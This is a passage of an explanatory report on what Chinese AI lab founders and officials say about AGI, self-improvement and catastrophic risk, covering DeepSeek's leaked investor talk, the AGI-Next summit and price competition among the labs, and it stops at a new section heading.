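# What Chinese AI lab leaders and policy elites say about AGI and catastrophic risk

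## The people, the terms and the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Several founders of Chinese AI companies say publicly that they are building it. Some of China's best-known computer scientists have warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI, and Communist Party and state bodies have included related warnings in official texts.

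People abroad mostly read these words as moves in a contest between China and the United States. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, pointed out in early 2025 that American talk of an "AI arms race" assumes that China is also racing towards AGI, which may not be true. If Chinese labs are racing, they may be racing one another for money, talent or pride, regardless of what American labs do. An agreement between the two governments could slow the effort if rivalry with the United States drives it, but would leave the motive in place if the rivalry is among Chinese companies.

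In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone wondering how seriously China takes AGI to first decide what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China".

### Companies and state bodies

The most important developers are four start-ups (DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) and three large internet companies (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance). The table gives the posts of Tang, Yang, Lin and Yao as listed in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (January 2026).

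| Developer | Models | People and background |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Hangzhou | DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, founder; grew out of the investment firm High-Flyer in 2023 |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai), Beijing | GLM | Tang Jie, founder |
| Moonshot AI, Beijing | Kimi | Yang Zhilin, chief executive |
| MiniMax, Shanghai | MiniMax | Yan Junjie, chief executive |
| Alibaba, Hangzhou | Qwen | Eddie Wu, chief executive; Lin Junyang, technical lead for Qwen |
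| Tencent, Shenzhen | Hunyuan | Yao Shunyu, principal AI researcher, formerly of OpenAI |
| ByteDance, Beijing | Doubao | Developer of TikTok; its AI lab goes by the name of Seed |

Most of these companies have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or alter them. ByteDance keeps its best models closed. The line between private company and state is not always clear. DeepSeek's parent company funded it for years, but by July 2026 the state owned part of DeepSeek, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

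On the official side, the highest body is the Politburo, two dozen senior figures from the Party, the government and the army, led by Xi Jinping. It publishes its views in short summaries of its meetings. The State Council is the executive branch of government and issues national plans. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the Cyberspace Administration of China the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Companies must register a model with it before a public launch. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, also addresses the public directly. *Qiushi* is the Party's main theory journal. A State Council plan carries more force than a *Qiushi* essay because it instructs officials, while the essay only shows which ideas the Party is willing to print under its own name.

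### What the terms mean

Defining AGI as AI that matches people at most intellectual work leaves open when it might arrive and whether it needs a body. People answer these questions differently. ChinaTalk uses the slang "AGI-pilled" for someone who expects AI to surpass people in essentially all kinds of thinking within years, not decades, and thinks this justifies huge investment. Graylin and colleagues found the Chinese labs less enthusiastic, treating AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and as one long-term goal among several. In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, instead describes an agent that grows up step by step, like a child, from a simulated room with toys to an apartment and then a town.

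Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. One imagined route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces a more capable successor, which then does the same, and so on. In *Mandate of AI*, Wang (2026) associates this route with Silicon Valley and contrasts it with a Chinese vision in which intelligence is meaningful only if it acts in the physical world. The contrast does not fit everyone, since Tang Jie has spoken of Zhipu's own research on superintelligence. Continual learning, a narrower idea, is a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training ends.

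Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or lasting harm to humanity. This could happen through loss of control (失控, *shīkòng*), where AI systems act in ways that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. It could also happen through misuse, for example if a terrorist group gets help from a model in making a biological weapon. Deepfakes, leaked data and lost jobs are harms too, but a speaker's concern about them is not evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

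### Two ambiguous words

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng*). *Tōngyòng* is an everyday word for "general" or "general-purpose", and the rest means "artificial intelligence". Chinese writers use the term both to translate "AGI" and to describe any AI that can do many different tasks, rather than a single task such as recognising faces. The chatbots of 2023 already fitted the second description. English translations of the term differ. When the Politburo stressed it in April 2023, Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translated it as "general artificial intelligence", while the South China Morning Post used "artificial general intelligence".

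The choice of translation can change what a policy document appears to mean. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI contains a phrase about data-driven 通用人工智能 models and theory. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, takes the term to mean AGI and concludes that the Party's idea of the AI frontier has always included it. If the term is translated as "general-purpose AI", the phrase describes research into versatile systems and doesn't suggest matching the human mind. *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, contradicts Jamestown's reading, because it identifies a March 2026 document as the first major national policy document to refer explicitly to AGI. That document uses the same Chinese term, and the newsletter issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) cautions that the term need not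 carry the connotations of the English "AGI".

Context usually helps show whether a text is about AGI. One about versatile software for hospitals and factories is probably not, and one about machines outdoing people probably is. People at companies often avoid the problem by using the English letters, as Zhipu and Tsinghua University did when they named their January 2026 summit AGI-Next. But the letters have become fashionable. Qian describes a Shanghai bar named after AGI and a vast Chinese online guide called "Way to AGI" that has drawn more than two million visitors. Among the guide's hundreds of documents, Qian found two articles that discuss AGI as a concept, while much of the rest is about making money with chatbots.

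The word 安全 (*ānquán*) causes as much trouble, since it means both "safety" and "security". Chinese standard-setters used "security" in the English title of their requirements for generative AI, but translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" in most places in the same document. Some analysts, including the Carnegie Endowment (2024), write "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear from context. The official formula 统筹发展和安全, an instruction to officials to plan development and 安全 together, is normally translated with "security".

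When Chinese regulators talk about "AI safety", they often have political content in mind, whereas an English reader may think of preventing runaway machines. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines standards that require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and refresh the list every month. The standards name 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Sample questions that accompanied them treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

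However, 安全 can cover more than censorship. Sheehan and Singer describe a government-backed framework of September 2025 that covers political content and also discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Because the word is this broad, an official who promises AI 安全 has expressed a concern about catastrophe only if the text names one.

### Four claims in one belief

To believe in a domestic AGI race is to believe four things at once:

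1. AGI is attainable soon.
2. Arriving early brings an advantage that latecomers cannot easily take away.
3. The rivals that matter include other Chinese labs.
4. The contest would go on if the rivalry with the United States ended.

People can hold any of these without the rest. A founder may expect AGI within five years and still see little advantage in being first, because competitors copy every advance within months. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that Chinese companies are built to be excellent fast followers. Following fast makes sense only if an early lead does not last.

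Rivalry between Chinese companies is evidence of an AGI race only if they are competing to reach more general AI first. Lambert reports that all the labs fear ByteDance. Wang, who heard the same, connects the fear with Doubao's success in winning users. Companies would compete for users even if nobody had heard of AGI, so this fear alone doesn't show that they are racing to build it.

The claim that the contest would outlast the American rivalry is the hardest to test, since nobody can observe a China without that rivalry. The only evidence is indirect, such as the reasons people give for wanting AGI, the competitors they measure themselves against, and what they do when another Chinese lab pulls ahead. American influence also has to be distinguished from rivalry with America. Alex Colville, in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, recalls Liang Wenfeng's statement that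 he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular. This suggests that an American product prompted DeepSeek's start, but not that Liang set out to beat America.

The answers will also differ between groups, so a single verdict on "China" would hide most of the differences. ChinaTalk concluded in early 2025 that founders such as Liang and Yang dreamed of AGI, while policymakers put practical gains first and investors wavered. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese companies, with the exceptions of Liang and Eddie Wu, talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, and that developers compete instead over efficiency, adoption and robotics.

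### What public statements can show

A grand goal helps founders attract investors, customers and recruits. Zhu Songchun says that most company people who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money. Zhu leads a competing approach and so has his own reasons to say this, but founders do have that incentive. Geopolitechs adds that a founder's remarks on AGI are often personal, because many companies have no agreed definition of it. Such remarks are good evidence of how a founder wants to appear, and better evidence of what the founder believes when he or she also gives something up for the goal, for instance by turning away revenue to keep scarce chips on research.

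Companies' actions are harder to fake than statements, but their purpose is often unclear. A data centre built for AGI looks much like one built for shopping assistants. ChinaTalk makes the same point about a $47 billion state fund for the chip industry, which ordinary economic or military aims could explain as well as the pursuit of AGI could.

When Chinese scientists sign a joint declaration with foreign scientists, they show what they are willing to accept in public. But the text is a compromise, and it does not show how many of their colleagues would agree. Speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences are better evidence in one respect. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that a talk nobody promotes in English mainly influences opinion within China, even if people suspect it is propaganda.

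Official texts usually have several audiences. Sheehan and Singer judge that the 2025 framework was written mainly for domestic readers, because its publishers launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event and the previous edition had already led to Chinese technical standards. That makes it better evidence of what officials think. The publishers also issued an English version and cited China's diplomatic initiative on AI, which suggests they wanted foreign readers too.

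Censorship affects every group and makes silence especially hard to interpret. Lambert noticed that Chinese researchers had little to say about the social risks of AI and at first attributed this to humility. He later corrected the passage to say that these researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. Kevin Xu's related explanation, in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), is that ordinary researchers in China spend little time forming such opinions because they have few ways to act on them.

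Lambert, Xu, Wang and Colville all joined the same nine-day tour of most of China's leading labs, which began in late April 2026. Wang notes that the heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are on record as building towards AGI. But when the visitors asked researchers about it in person, they kept hearing the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself." Wang thinks the researchers were being cautious, because their own redundancy was the safest future to describe to Westerners who might write everything down. Xu heard almost the same words at several labs and took them as wonder that a machine might outdo its maker. Colville heard a version from a Moonshot researcher who was more concerned about jobs than about existential risk, and reports it only as the man's definition of AGI.

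These accounts may describe some of the same conversations, so they amount to one observation interpreted in three ways. Colville's account has some outside support, because Graylin and colleagues recorded a nearly identical working definition from the labs in July. The answer is also less modest than it sounds, because the people giving it are AI researchers, and a machine that could replace them could do the work that recursive self-improvement depends on.

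Colville warns that the visitors' hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. Lambert came home thinking that Chinese labs feel more like an ecosystem than like warring tribes. But a reader who claimed to work at one of those labs commented on his article that the tribalism was real, and that people had perhaps not wanted to show it to a visitor.

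## What founders say about building AGI

### The leaked transcript

The fullest account of AGI by the head of a Chinese lab comes from a leaked talk. On 20 May 2026, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek spoke online for about four hours to investors in the company's first outside funding round. The host asked them not to record the session or pass on sensitive figures, such as the number of chips DeepSeek owned, but a transcript began to circulate in China in late July. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* relays reports that the leak made Liang so angry that he paused a new funding round and again postponed the company's stock market listing.

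Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text. Gelonghui, a Chinese investment site, published a long Chinese version and noted that it was unconfirmed. The Low Down, a newsletter by the consultancy Momentum Works, translated some of the questions and answers into English and warns of possible errors. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, used the AI model Claude to translate another version, which its Chinese editors had lightly reworded.

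Most press coverage is based on the same transcript, so it adds no independent support. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, for example, relays a report by the state-owned outlet Yicai, which cites the transcript. But one report, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026), was published before the leak, on 22 May, two days after the meeting. It says Liang told investors that open-source AGI research would come before commercialisation, which supports his main message but not his roadmap or figures.

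The gist of Gelonghui's text is more reliable than its exact wording, because the text contains the kind of mistakes that speech-recognition software makes. One probable mistake concerns AGI itself. An investor asks Liang why continual learning should come before "general intelligence", and whether DeepSeek will go on to build general intelligence too. The question is odd, because Liang had just explained that AGI is his goal. He replies that building it by hand today would be tiring and labour-intensive, which is what he had said earlier about embodied intelligence (AI that acts in the physical world through a robot body). Both speakers probably said "embodied". The Low Down translates the passage as it stands, so its readers read that "general intelligence becomes easy" after continual learning, when Liang was probably talking about robots.

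### Liang's road to AGI

Liang describes AI development as a staircase, with each step resting on the one below. Language models came first. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The step for 2026 is agents, which carry out long tasks by using software and checking the results. Liang expects each technique to reach a limit. He says chain of thought took models past the best people at olympiad mathematics and programming but did not produce AGI. He expects agents to eventually solve every problem within their reach and still be unable to replace an employee.

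Liang explains what is missing with the example of a new recruit. After two months at a company, a recruit who is told to "get Xiao Wang" knows what to do. An AI model hasn't had those two months, so somebody has to tell it who Xiao Wang is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him. Liang thinks current models already outperform people when they have complete instructions and all the relevant background, but nobody can write down all the background to a job. A model capable of continual learning would pick it up as the recruit does.

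The next step is self-iteration. Liang says that once a model can learn continually, it will be able to do everything people can do, including the research needed to produce its own successor. He calls this a "singularity" but quickly retracts the word, saying that people use it out of habit and that he expects a gradual and possibly long process. Embodied intelligence comes last because models could by then do most of the engineering, and he likes this order partly because it requires the least work from his staff.

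Self-iteration is close to the centre of what Liang means by AGI, but English readers could easily miss this step. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) goes straight from continual learning to embodied intelligence, and The Low Down left out the opening talk in which Liang sets out the stages. When an investor asked what AGI should do first, Liang answered that, leaving robots aside, DeepSeek's definition of AGI, or its hope for AGI, was a system that could develop the next version of the model. The Low Down's translation keeps the hope but drops the word "definition". So at least in this meeting, Liang treated recursive self-improvement as a test of whether AGI had arrived rather than as a distant consequence of it.

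Another investor asked whether a gradual process meant there would be no critical point. Liang agreed that there would be none, but said progress "may" become non-linear further on, because better AI models speed up the research that produces the next ones. He gave no rate and did not predict an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI far surpasses people within a short time. He also saw no limit yet to the gains from making language models larger, and said DeepSeek had too few chips to have come near one.

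DeepSeek already tries to apply the idea on a small scale. Liang told the investors that its next model was meant first to help DeepSeek's own staff build the following one faster. Many of his colleagues consider this the quickest way to AGI, he said, although today's models still work alongside people rather than on their own. TechNode adds that DeepSeek is prioritizing coding agents because they could improve both its products and its research.

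Continual learning is much further from working. Liang said that nobody in the world had found a good method, and that DeepSeek had several promising ideas but had not got any of them to work. He compared the search to a lucky dip that anyone can try, and said it needs few chips and no full-time researchers. By contrast, half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data in the spring of 2026, which means preparing by hand the examples that models learn from. Liang's roadmap leads to machines that design their successors, but he said that at this stage progress in AI came down to such labelling.

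Liang gave no date for AGI. Asked how long it would take, he said Chinese developers could match foreign ones within a year or two under the current approach, perhaps even in 2026. But he said this would still not be AGI, which would at least have to learn continually. Elsewhere he said DeepSeek would definitely achieve AGI if the team stayed together, and that setbacks could only delay it.

There is reason to suspect salesmanship in Liang's certainty, since he was speaking to people who had just invested in the company. But much of the rest of what he said would make a poor sales pitch. He told them that consumer products and business revenue were by-products of AGI research, and compared them to sesame seeds in front of a watermelon. He had also put up 40% of the funding round himself, according to The Low Down. ChinaTalk considers his conviction hard to doubt because he has invested so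 much of his own wealth in it.

But the watermelon is also a commercial image. Liang said he had no doubt that AGI would be worth a great deal of money, and he presented holding back on profits as a way to raise the odds of building it. An investor could accept all this without caring about the mystery of intelligence. Liang's belief in AGI and his case for buying shares in DeepSeek support the same choices, so the transcript alone cannot show how he would behave if they conflicted.

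### How far behind the United States

Liang gave several figures for the American lead within a single answer. He began with 12 months, changed that to 12 to 18 months, then to 6 to 12, and then said that "simply put" DeepSeek was two years behind. He settled on one to two years behind with one-twentieth of the computing power. He called this DeepSeek's "narrative" and wanted to change it so that DeepSeek would be six months behind, or even three, with a larger but still modest fraction of American computing power.

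Part of DeepSeek's saving in computing power comes from being behind, and it would shrink as the lag did. Liang said that being behind gives a lab more time to find clever methods. A lab that repeats a result a year or two later also knows that it can be done and may have read how others did it. The formula therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek could have used one-twentieth of the chips to do the same work at the same time as an American lab.

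He said DeepSeek had chips equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H series, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. He put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses on any given piece of text, and the largest Chinese models at tens of billions. The American figure can only be his estimate, because the leading American labs do not publish the size of their models. Training a model of that size, he said, would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting the experiments that have to come first. He hoped to start training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 or in 2027.

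Liang attributed every other difference to chips. He saw almost no gap in natural talent, because he thought chance largely determines which gifted Chinese researchers go abroad and which stay. He said those in China learn less because they can run fewer experiments. He did not expect Chinese labs to overtake American ones across the board while the Americans had at least ten times as much computing power, though he thought they might in a few chosen areas. He also did not expect any developer to keep a large technical lead permanently. He thought developers would differ in the long run mainly in cost and in how early they reached each result, and a little in how pleasant their products were to use.

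### What Liang said before he had investors

Liang had spoken at length in public only twice before. CGTN (2025), China's state-run international broadcaster, noted in January 2025 that he had given interviews only to a sub-brand of the business outlet 36Kr, in 2023 and 2024. Yu Lili (于) interviewed him for *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) the month his investment firm named its new AI company DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates Yu's second interview with him, published in July 2024. The two interviews let us see what changed once he had shareholders.

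| | May 2023 | July 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Readers of the Chinese business press | Readers of the Chinese business press | Investors, in private |
| Reason for building AGI | Curiosity | Curiosity, and a wish that China should contribute original work | Goodwill towards the world; AGI's usefulness and commercial value |
| Time to AGI | No estimate | "two, five, or ten years" | No estimate |
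| Route | Language models, then models with vision | Bets on mathematics and code, on multimodality and on language | Agents, continual learning, self-iteration, embodied intelligence |
| Gap with the leaders abroad | Expected large and small firms to have their own language models by 2024 | Originality against imitation; China needs four times the computing power for the same result | Chips; one to two years behind on one-twentieth of the computing power |

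The goal has stayed the same. In 2023 Liang told Yu that DeepSeek was going to do AGI and that he probably could not find a commercial reason for it, because basic research has such low returns. He thought human intelligence might essentially be language, so a language model could produce something like it, and he wanted to find out whether this was true. He had already talked to venture capitalists, who wanted to sell their stakes early and had little patience for research, so his remarks were unlikely to be just a pitch for their money.

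Liang had also spent heavily on AI chips before AGI became fashionable. His investment firm had about 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. When Yu suggested that the chips were really for predicting prices, Liang answered that a few would have been enough for that. He gave this explanation after the fact, but the purchases are hard to attribute to the excitement that followed ChatGPT. They and his three years of consistent statements are the best evidence that he believes in the goal of building AGI.

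His roadmap has been less stable. In 2024 he said that even DeepSeek had no agreed route to AGI. Multimodality, the ability to handle images and sound as well as text, was then one of three main bets. By 2026 he said that products need it but that it does not raise the upper limit of intelligence. The sequence of steps he showed his investors may change just as much in the next two years.

His statements about the United States have changed most. In 2024 he dismissed talk of a one- or two-year lag and said the real difference was between originality and imitation. He thought Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for original work. In 2026 he gave the lag in years and blamed it almost entirely on chips. This isn't a complete reversal, because he had already named the American ban on advanced chips as a problem in the 2024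 interview. DeepSeek had also become well known for original work in the meantime. Still, the newer explanation served his interests, since he had just raised money and wanted to spend as much of it as possible on chips.

### Zhipu and the AGI-Next summit

Several of DeepSeek's best-known competitors spoke publicly at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, though DeepSeek did not take part. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who had just listed Zhipu on the Hong Kong stock exchange, hosted the summit. Two partial translations exist, one by ChinaTalk and one in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

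Tang dates his ambition to 2019, when Zhipu grew out of research at the university. He says he and his colleagues asked themselves whether they could make machines think, "even just a little bit, like humans". Their laboratory had a good international standing in two other fields of AI, but they stopped work on both to concentrate on large models. This fits his view that AGI takes years of effort and brings no quick wins. He told this founding story as chief scientist of a newly listed company, to an audience he had invited.

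Tang made a modest claim about superintelligence in his speech. He said computers already store more than people, search faster, and run programs too complex for people to follow. Combining these abilities, he said, might produce "so-called" superintelligence, perhaps beyond people in certain areas. By that standard, a system could be superintelligent without outperforming people at most kinds of thinking. Tang was just as modest about memory and continual learning, which he said might together make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans".

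Tang was bolder about timing, saying that a new approach to building AI would definitely appear in 2026. He suggested that it might come from continual learning, memory or combining text with other kinds of input. He argued that labs were spending so much for such small improvements that someone would be forced to find a better method. He hoped that Zhipu would find it but admitted that it might not.

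Zhipu chose its direction more in response to the market. Tang recalled that the company rushed out a chatbot in 2023 and found about a dozen similar products already available, none with the users its makers had expected. After DeepSeek's success, he decided that the chatbot contest was over. Following an internal debate in early 2025, Zhipu bet on coding. Tang gave a commercial reason for this choice, though coding may well be a step towards AGI, as Liang also thinks.

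Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, discussed AGI in an interview with the founder of Xueqiu, a Chinese site for investors. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he recalls that many people once thought better algorithms could lead directly to AGI. As models grew, the same people began to worry that the internet would run out of usable text. Zhang concludes that the main obstacle changes over time. His answer is about strategy and doesn't commit Zhipu to a date for reaching AGI.

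### The odds of a Chinese lead

The most quoted exchange at AGI-Next was about whether a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Yao Shunyu of Tencent called the probability "quite high". He reasoned that Chinese companies quickly reproduce any discovery and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. He said this outcome depends above all on China being able to make advanced chips and on more people being willing to take on research that might fail.

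Lin Junyang of Alibaba called the question dangerous and at first talked about America's advantage in computing power. When the moderator pressed him for a number, he said 20%, which he considered very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his estimate as less than 20%, but ChinaTalk's transcript has 20%. Tang gave no number.

Nobody here was estimating the chance of AGI. AGI could arrive without a Chinese company leading the industry, and the reverse is also possible. Yao's optimism was specifically about China's ability to catch up and pull ahead after someone else's discovery. Earlier in the same discussion, he had said that OpenAI was the company most likely to produce the next big change of method by 2027.

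Tang's remark on the gap with American models was quoted almost as widely as Lin's number. ChinaTalk translates him as saying that the gap "might still be widening", and Geopolitechs as saying that it "may not have narrowed". His reason was that most American models are closed, so Chinese developers' success among open models makes them look better than they are. This was an awkward admission for someone whose company had just sold shares to the public, which makes it more believable. But it could also support a case for more help. Tang went on to suggest that the government could help improve conditions for researchers, and the moderator closed the panel by appealing for more capital and computing power for China's AGI industry.

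### Gradual self-improvement

Yao's view of self-improvement is close to the one Liang gave his investors four months later. Yao said it had already begun, citing Anthropic's Claude, which was writing 95% of the code for its own project, and the coding company Cursor, which was retraining its models every few hours on data from its users. He saw "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". He found it hard to say how anyone would recognise a real self-learning system. It might make steady profits in financial markets or solve an old scientific problem, but researchers had not agreed on what to look for.

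Lin was less impressed. He said that technical progress felt linear to the people making it, while the public experienced it as a series of shocks. Asked about automated AI researchers, he said that they might not need much ability to teach themselves, because training a model could become standardised work that a machine could do. He thought it was more important for AI to learn to understand its users. On his view, recursive self-improvement is possible, at least in its early stages, but it is a fairly ordinary kind of automation.

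Liang, Yao and Lin therefore all reject the idea that AI will take off in a single moment, though only Liang includes self-iteration in the definition of AGI. This view affects how much they would expect to gain by being first. If self-improvement comes in small steps, a lab a few months behind may still be able to follow. But if progress compounds, as Liang suggests, that gap could come to matter more. None of the three worked through these implications for his audience.

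### Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax

Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google Brain and Meta AI, co-founded Moonshot AI in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. His talk at AGI-Next was mostly about making models learn more from the same amount of text and handle longer documents. On why to build AGI, he quoted an answer from his own model, Kimi: giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and fear must not halt progress.

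This is a statement of values, and Yang attached no forecast to it. It was also an effective advertisement, since the chief executive used his own product to make the argument. The technical part of the talk is better evidence of what Moonshot was doing. Yang wanted better agents, and he claimed that Kimi could make two or three hundred calls to outside tools in a single task.

In September 2025, Eddie Wu of Alibaba called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence as the goal beyond it. He was speaking at the annual conference of Alibaba's cloud business, to the people most likely to rent computing power from the company, and customers who expect superintelligence have a good reason to rent more. Wu may believe what he said, but he had a commercial reason to say it either way.

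Lin's account of the same company, less than four months later, was more down to earth. He said that American labs put a huge amount of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its computing power to meet commitments to customers. He also described AGI in more modest terms than Wu, as solving rare problems for which a user has looked everywhere for help and found none. The two accounts do not contradict each other, because Wu was describing Alibaba's long-term goal and Lin its present work. But a reader who relied only on Wu's speech would overestimate how much computing power Alibaba had free for research on superintelligence.

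Yan Junjie of MiniMax shares the goal of AGI, as Wang noted, but that does not show how soon he expects to reach it.

### Founders with other priorities

Not every Chinese AI company sells itself with AGI. Kai-Fu Lee, the chief executive of 01.AI, appeared on a programme of China's state broadcaster in February 2026. Li's *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026) summarises the message as a prediction that 2026 would be the first year in which companies put teams of AI agents to work. Lee described the value of agents in terms of what they do for businesses. This emphasis is to be expected from someone who sells AI to companies, and it does not amount to rejecting AGI. But it shows that a well-known founder can make a confident case for AI based on what customers can use this year.

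Yao puts usefulness first for a different reason. He said at AGI-Next that most people, most of the time, do not need a very intelligent model. A chatbot asked what to eat today gives a better answer if it knows the weather and the tastes of the user's family, and a stronger model would add little. Companies do pay for more intelligence, he said, because it saves them work. Tencent makes most of its products for consumers, so his view of what users need is also a strategy for the company.

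TMTPost's *10 Key Reflections on China's Tech Giant Tencent's AI Second Half* explains Yao's broader argument that AI has entered a "second half". For a long time, researchers looked for methods and built separate systems for translation and Go. Now that general methods exist, Yao thinks the harder task is to find the right problems for them. This view is compatible with expecting AGI soon, but it shifts attention from when machines will match people to how AI is used.

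The mood was similar at the summit, which had AGI in its name but where much of the discussion was about what to sell next. *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026), published in the business magazine Caixin, reports that executives at the event called for a move from chatbots to agents that could handle complicated real-world tasks.

Companies sometimes use the term AGI in their marketing. At the Shanghai Forum, a conference at Fudan University, one company's speaker praised a general-purpose model for serving every customer in over 200 languages and compared it to Coca-Cola, which is the same all over the world. The speaker then presented the company's "very unique definition" of AGI, which it had used "from day one, four years ago". A company that writes its own definition can also decide when it has met it. Liang's definition is easier to hold him to, because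 whether a model has developed its successor is a yes-or-no question.

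## How the labs compete with one another

Chinese AI companies undercut one another's prices, seek money from the same investors, and bid for the same researchers and chips. They may be doing this to reach AGI first, to win customers and capital, or in response to pressure from the United States.

Each motive would lead to different behaviour. A company racing to AGI would keep its chips and best people on research even if customers had to wait. A company competing for customers would sell at a loss to keep them. If pressure from the United States were the main cause, companies should behave differently when that pressure changed, for instance if Washington let Nvidia sell its best chips in China.

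### The 2024 price war

DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2024 with V2, an open-weight model that cost very little to run. According to ChinaTalk's translation of Liang's July 2024 interview, running it cost 1 yuan per million tokens, the short pieces of text by which labs bill customers. That was about a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut prices five days later but, according to Liang, only for an entry-level product. ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu then cut their prices too.

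Liang said he had not meant to start a price war and was very surprised by how sensitive everyone was about prices. DeepSeek had simply added a small profit to its costs. Those costs had fallen because its researchers had redesigned how the model keeps track of earlier text, which now took 5–13% of the usual memory. Liang knew that larger companies had much higher costs and had not expected any of them to sell at a loss. A second translation, The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), gives the same account of his surprise and reasons.

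DeepSeek's part in the price war seems to have come more from pursuing AGI than from seeking customers. Liang said a company interested only in products could reasonably have copied Llama, Meta's open-weight model, as most Chinese companies did. DeepSeek studied new designs because it wanted to build more capable models with limited resources, which also made them cheap to run. American export controls were one reason its resources were limited, so they probably contributed indirectly to the price war.

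The larger companies' response looks more like a fight for customers. Selling at a loss uses money and chips that could go into research. But the claim that they sold at a loss comes from a competitor. Records of how ByteDance and Alibaba divided their chips that summer would be better evidence. If they moved chips from training to serving customers, they were putting protecting their market ahead of pursuing AGI.

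### Pricing in 2026

Price cuts have since become routine. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) lists a cut of up to 99% by the electronics company Xiaomi in May 2026 and a cut of up to 97.5% in June by Tencent's cloud business on the DeepSeek V4 models it offers. In August, DeepSeek began charging half price outside busy hours, and it lowered prices again in September.

Zhou finds that most labs set their prices according to where they want to stand among their competitors. DeepSeek starts from its costs instead. Liang told investors that he wanted the equipment behind DeepSeek's API, the paid service that lets other companies' software use its models, to pay for itself in ten months. Equipment that did so and lasted five years would bring in six times its purchase price, leaving a gross margin of 83% before electricity, salaries and research. Zhou cites a report that the actual margin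 in the first seven months of 2026 was 82.9%.

Liang called this a reasonable profit. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the leaked transcript, someone watching the meeting objected that it was too high, and Liang agreed there was room for cuts.

Liang thought that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were several times higher than DeepSeek's. At DeepSeek's price, a company with three times its costs would have a gross margin of only 50%, and one with six times its costs would have none. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), a Chinese business site's edition of the transcript, summarises Liang as saying that outsiders can no longer make money by running DeepSeek's models themselves. Liang presents the price as restraint, but it also protects DeepSeek from competition, whether or not he intends it to.

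Liang also said that raising the API's price would hardly reduce use and that lowering it further would hardly increase use. If so, DeepSeek gives up profit by charging so little and gains few users, which supports his claim that commercial gain is not his first aim. The half-price hours fit less well with putting research first, because a lab short of chips could use those quiet hours for experiments. DeepSeek may use them for both experiments and discounted API service.

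Moonshot AI competes more on performance. Zhou reports that its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. That is more than the tens of billions Liang gave for the largest Chinese models. Based on a test by an Nvidia distributor, renting the hardware for K3 to read a million tokens and write another million would cost about $17.70. Moonshot's own costs will differ, but K3 is unlikely to be cheap to run. A company that only wanted to sell cheap tokens would have little reason to build such a model, so K3 is better evidence than any of the price cuts that the labs compete on capability. Moonshot's motive may still be commercial, since customers pay for capability too.

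### Too many labs

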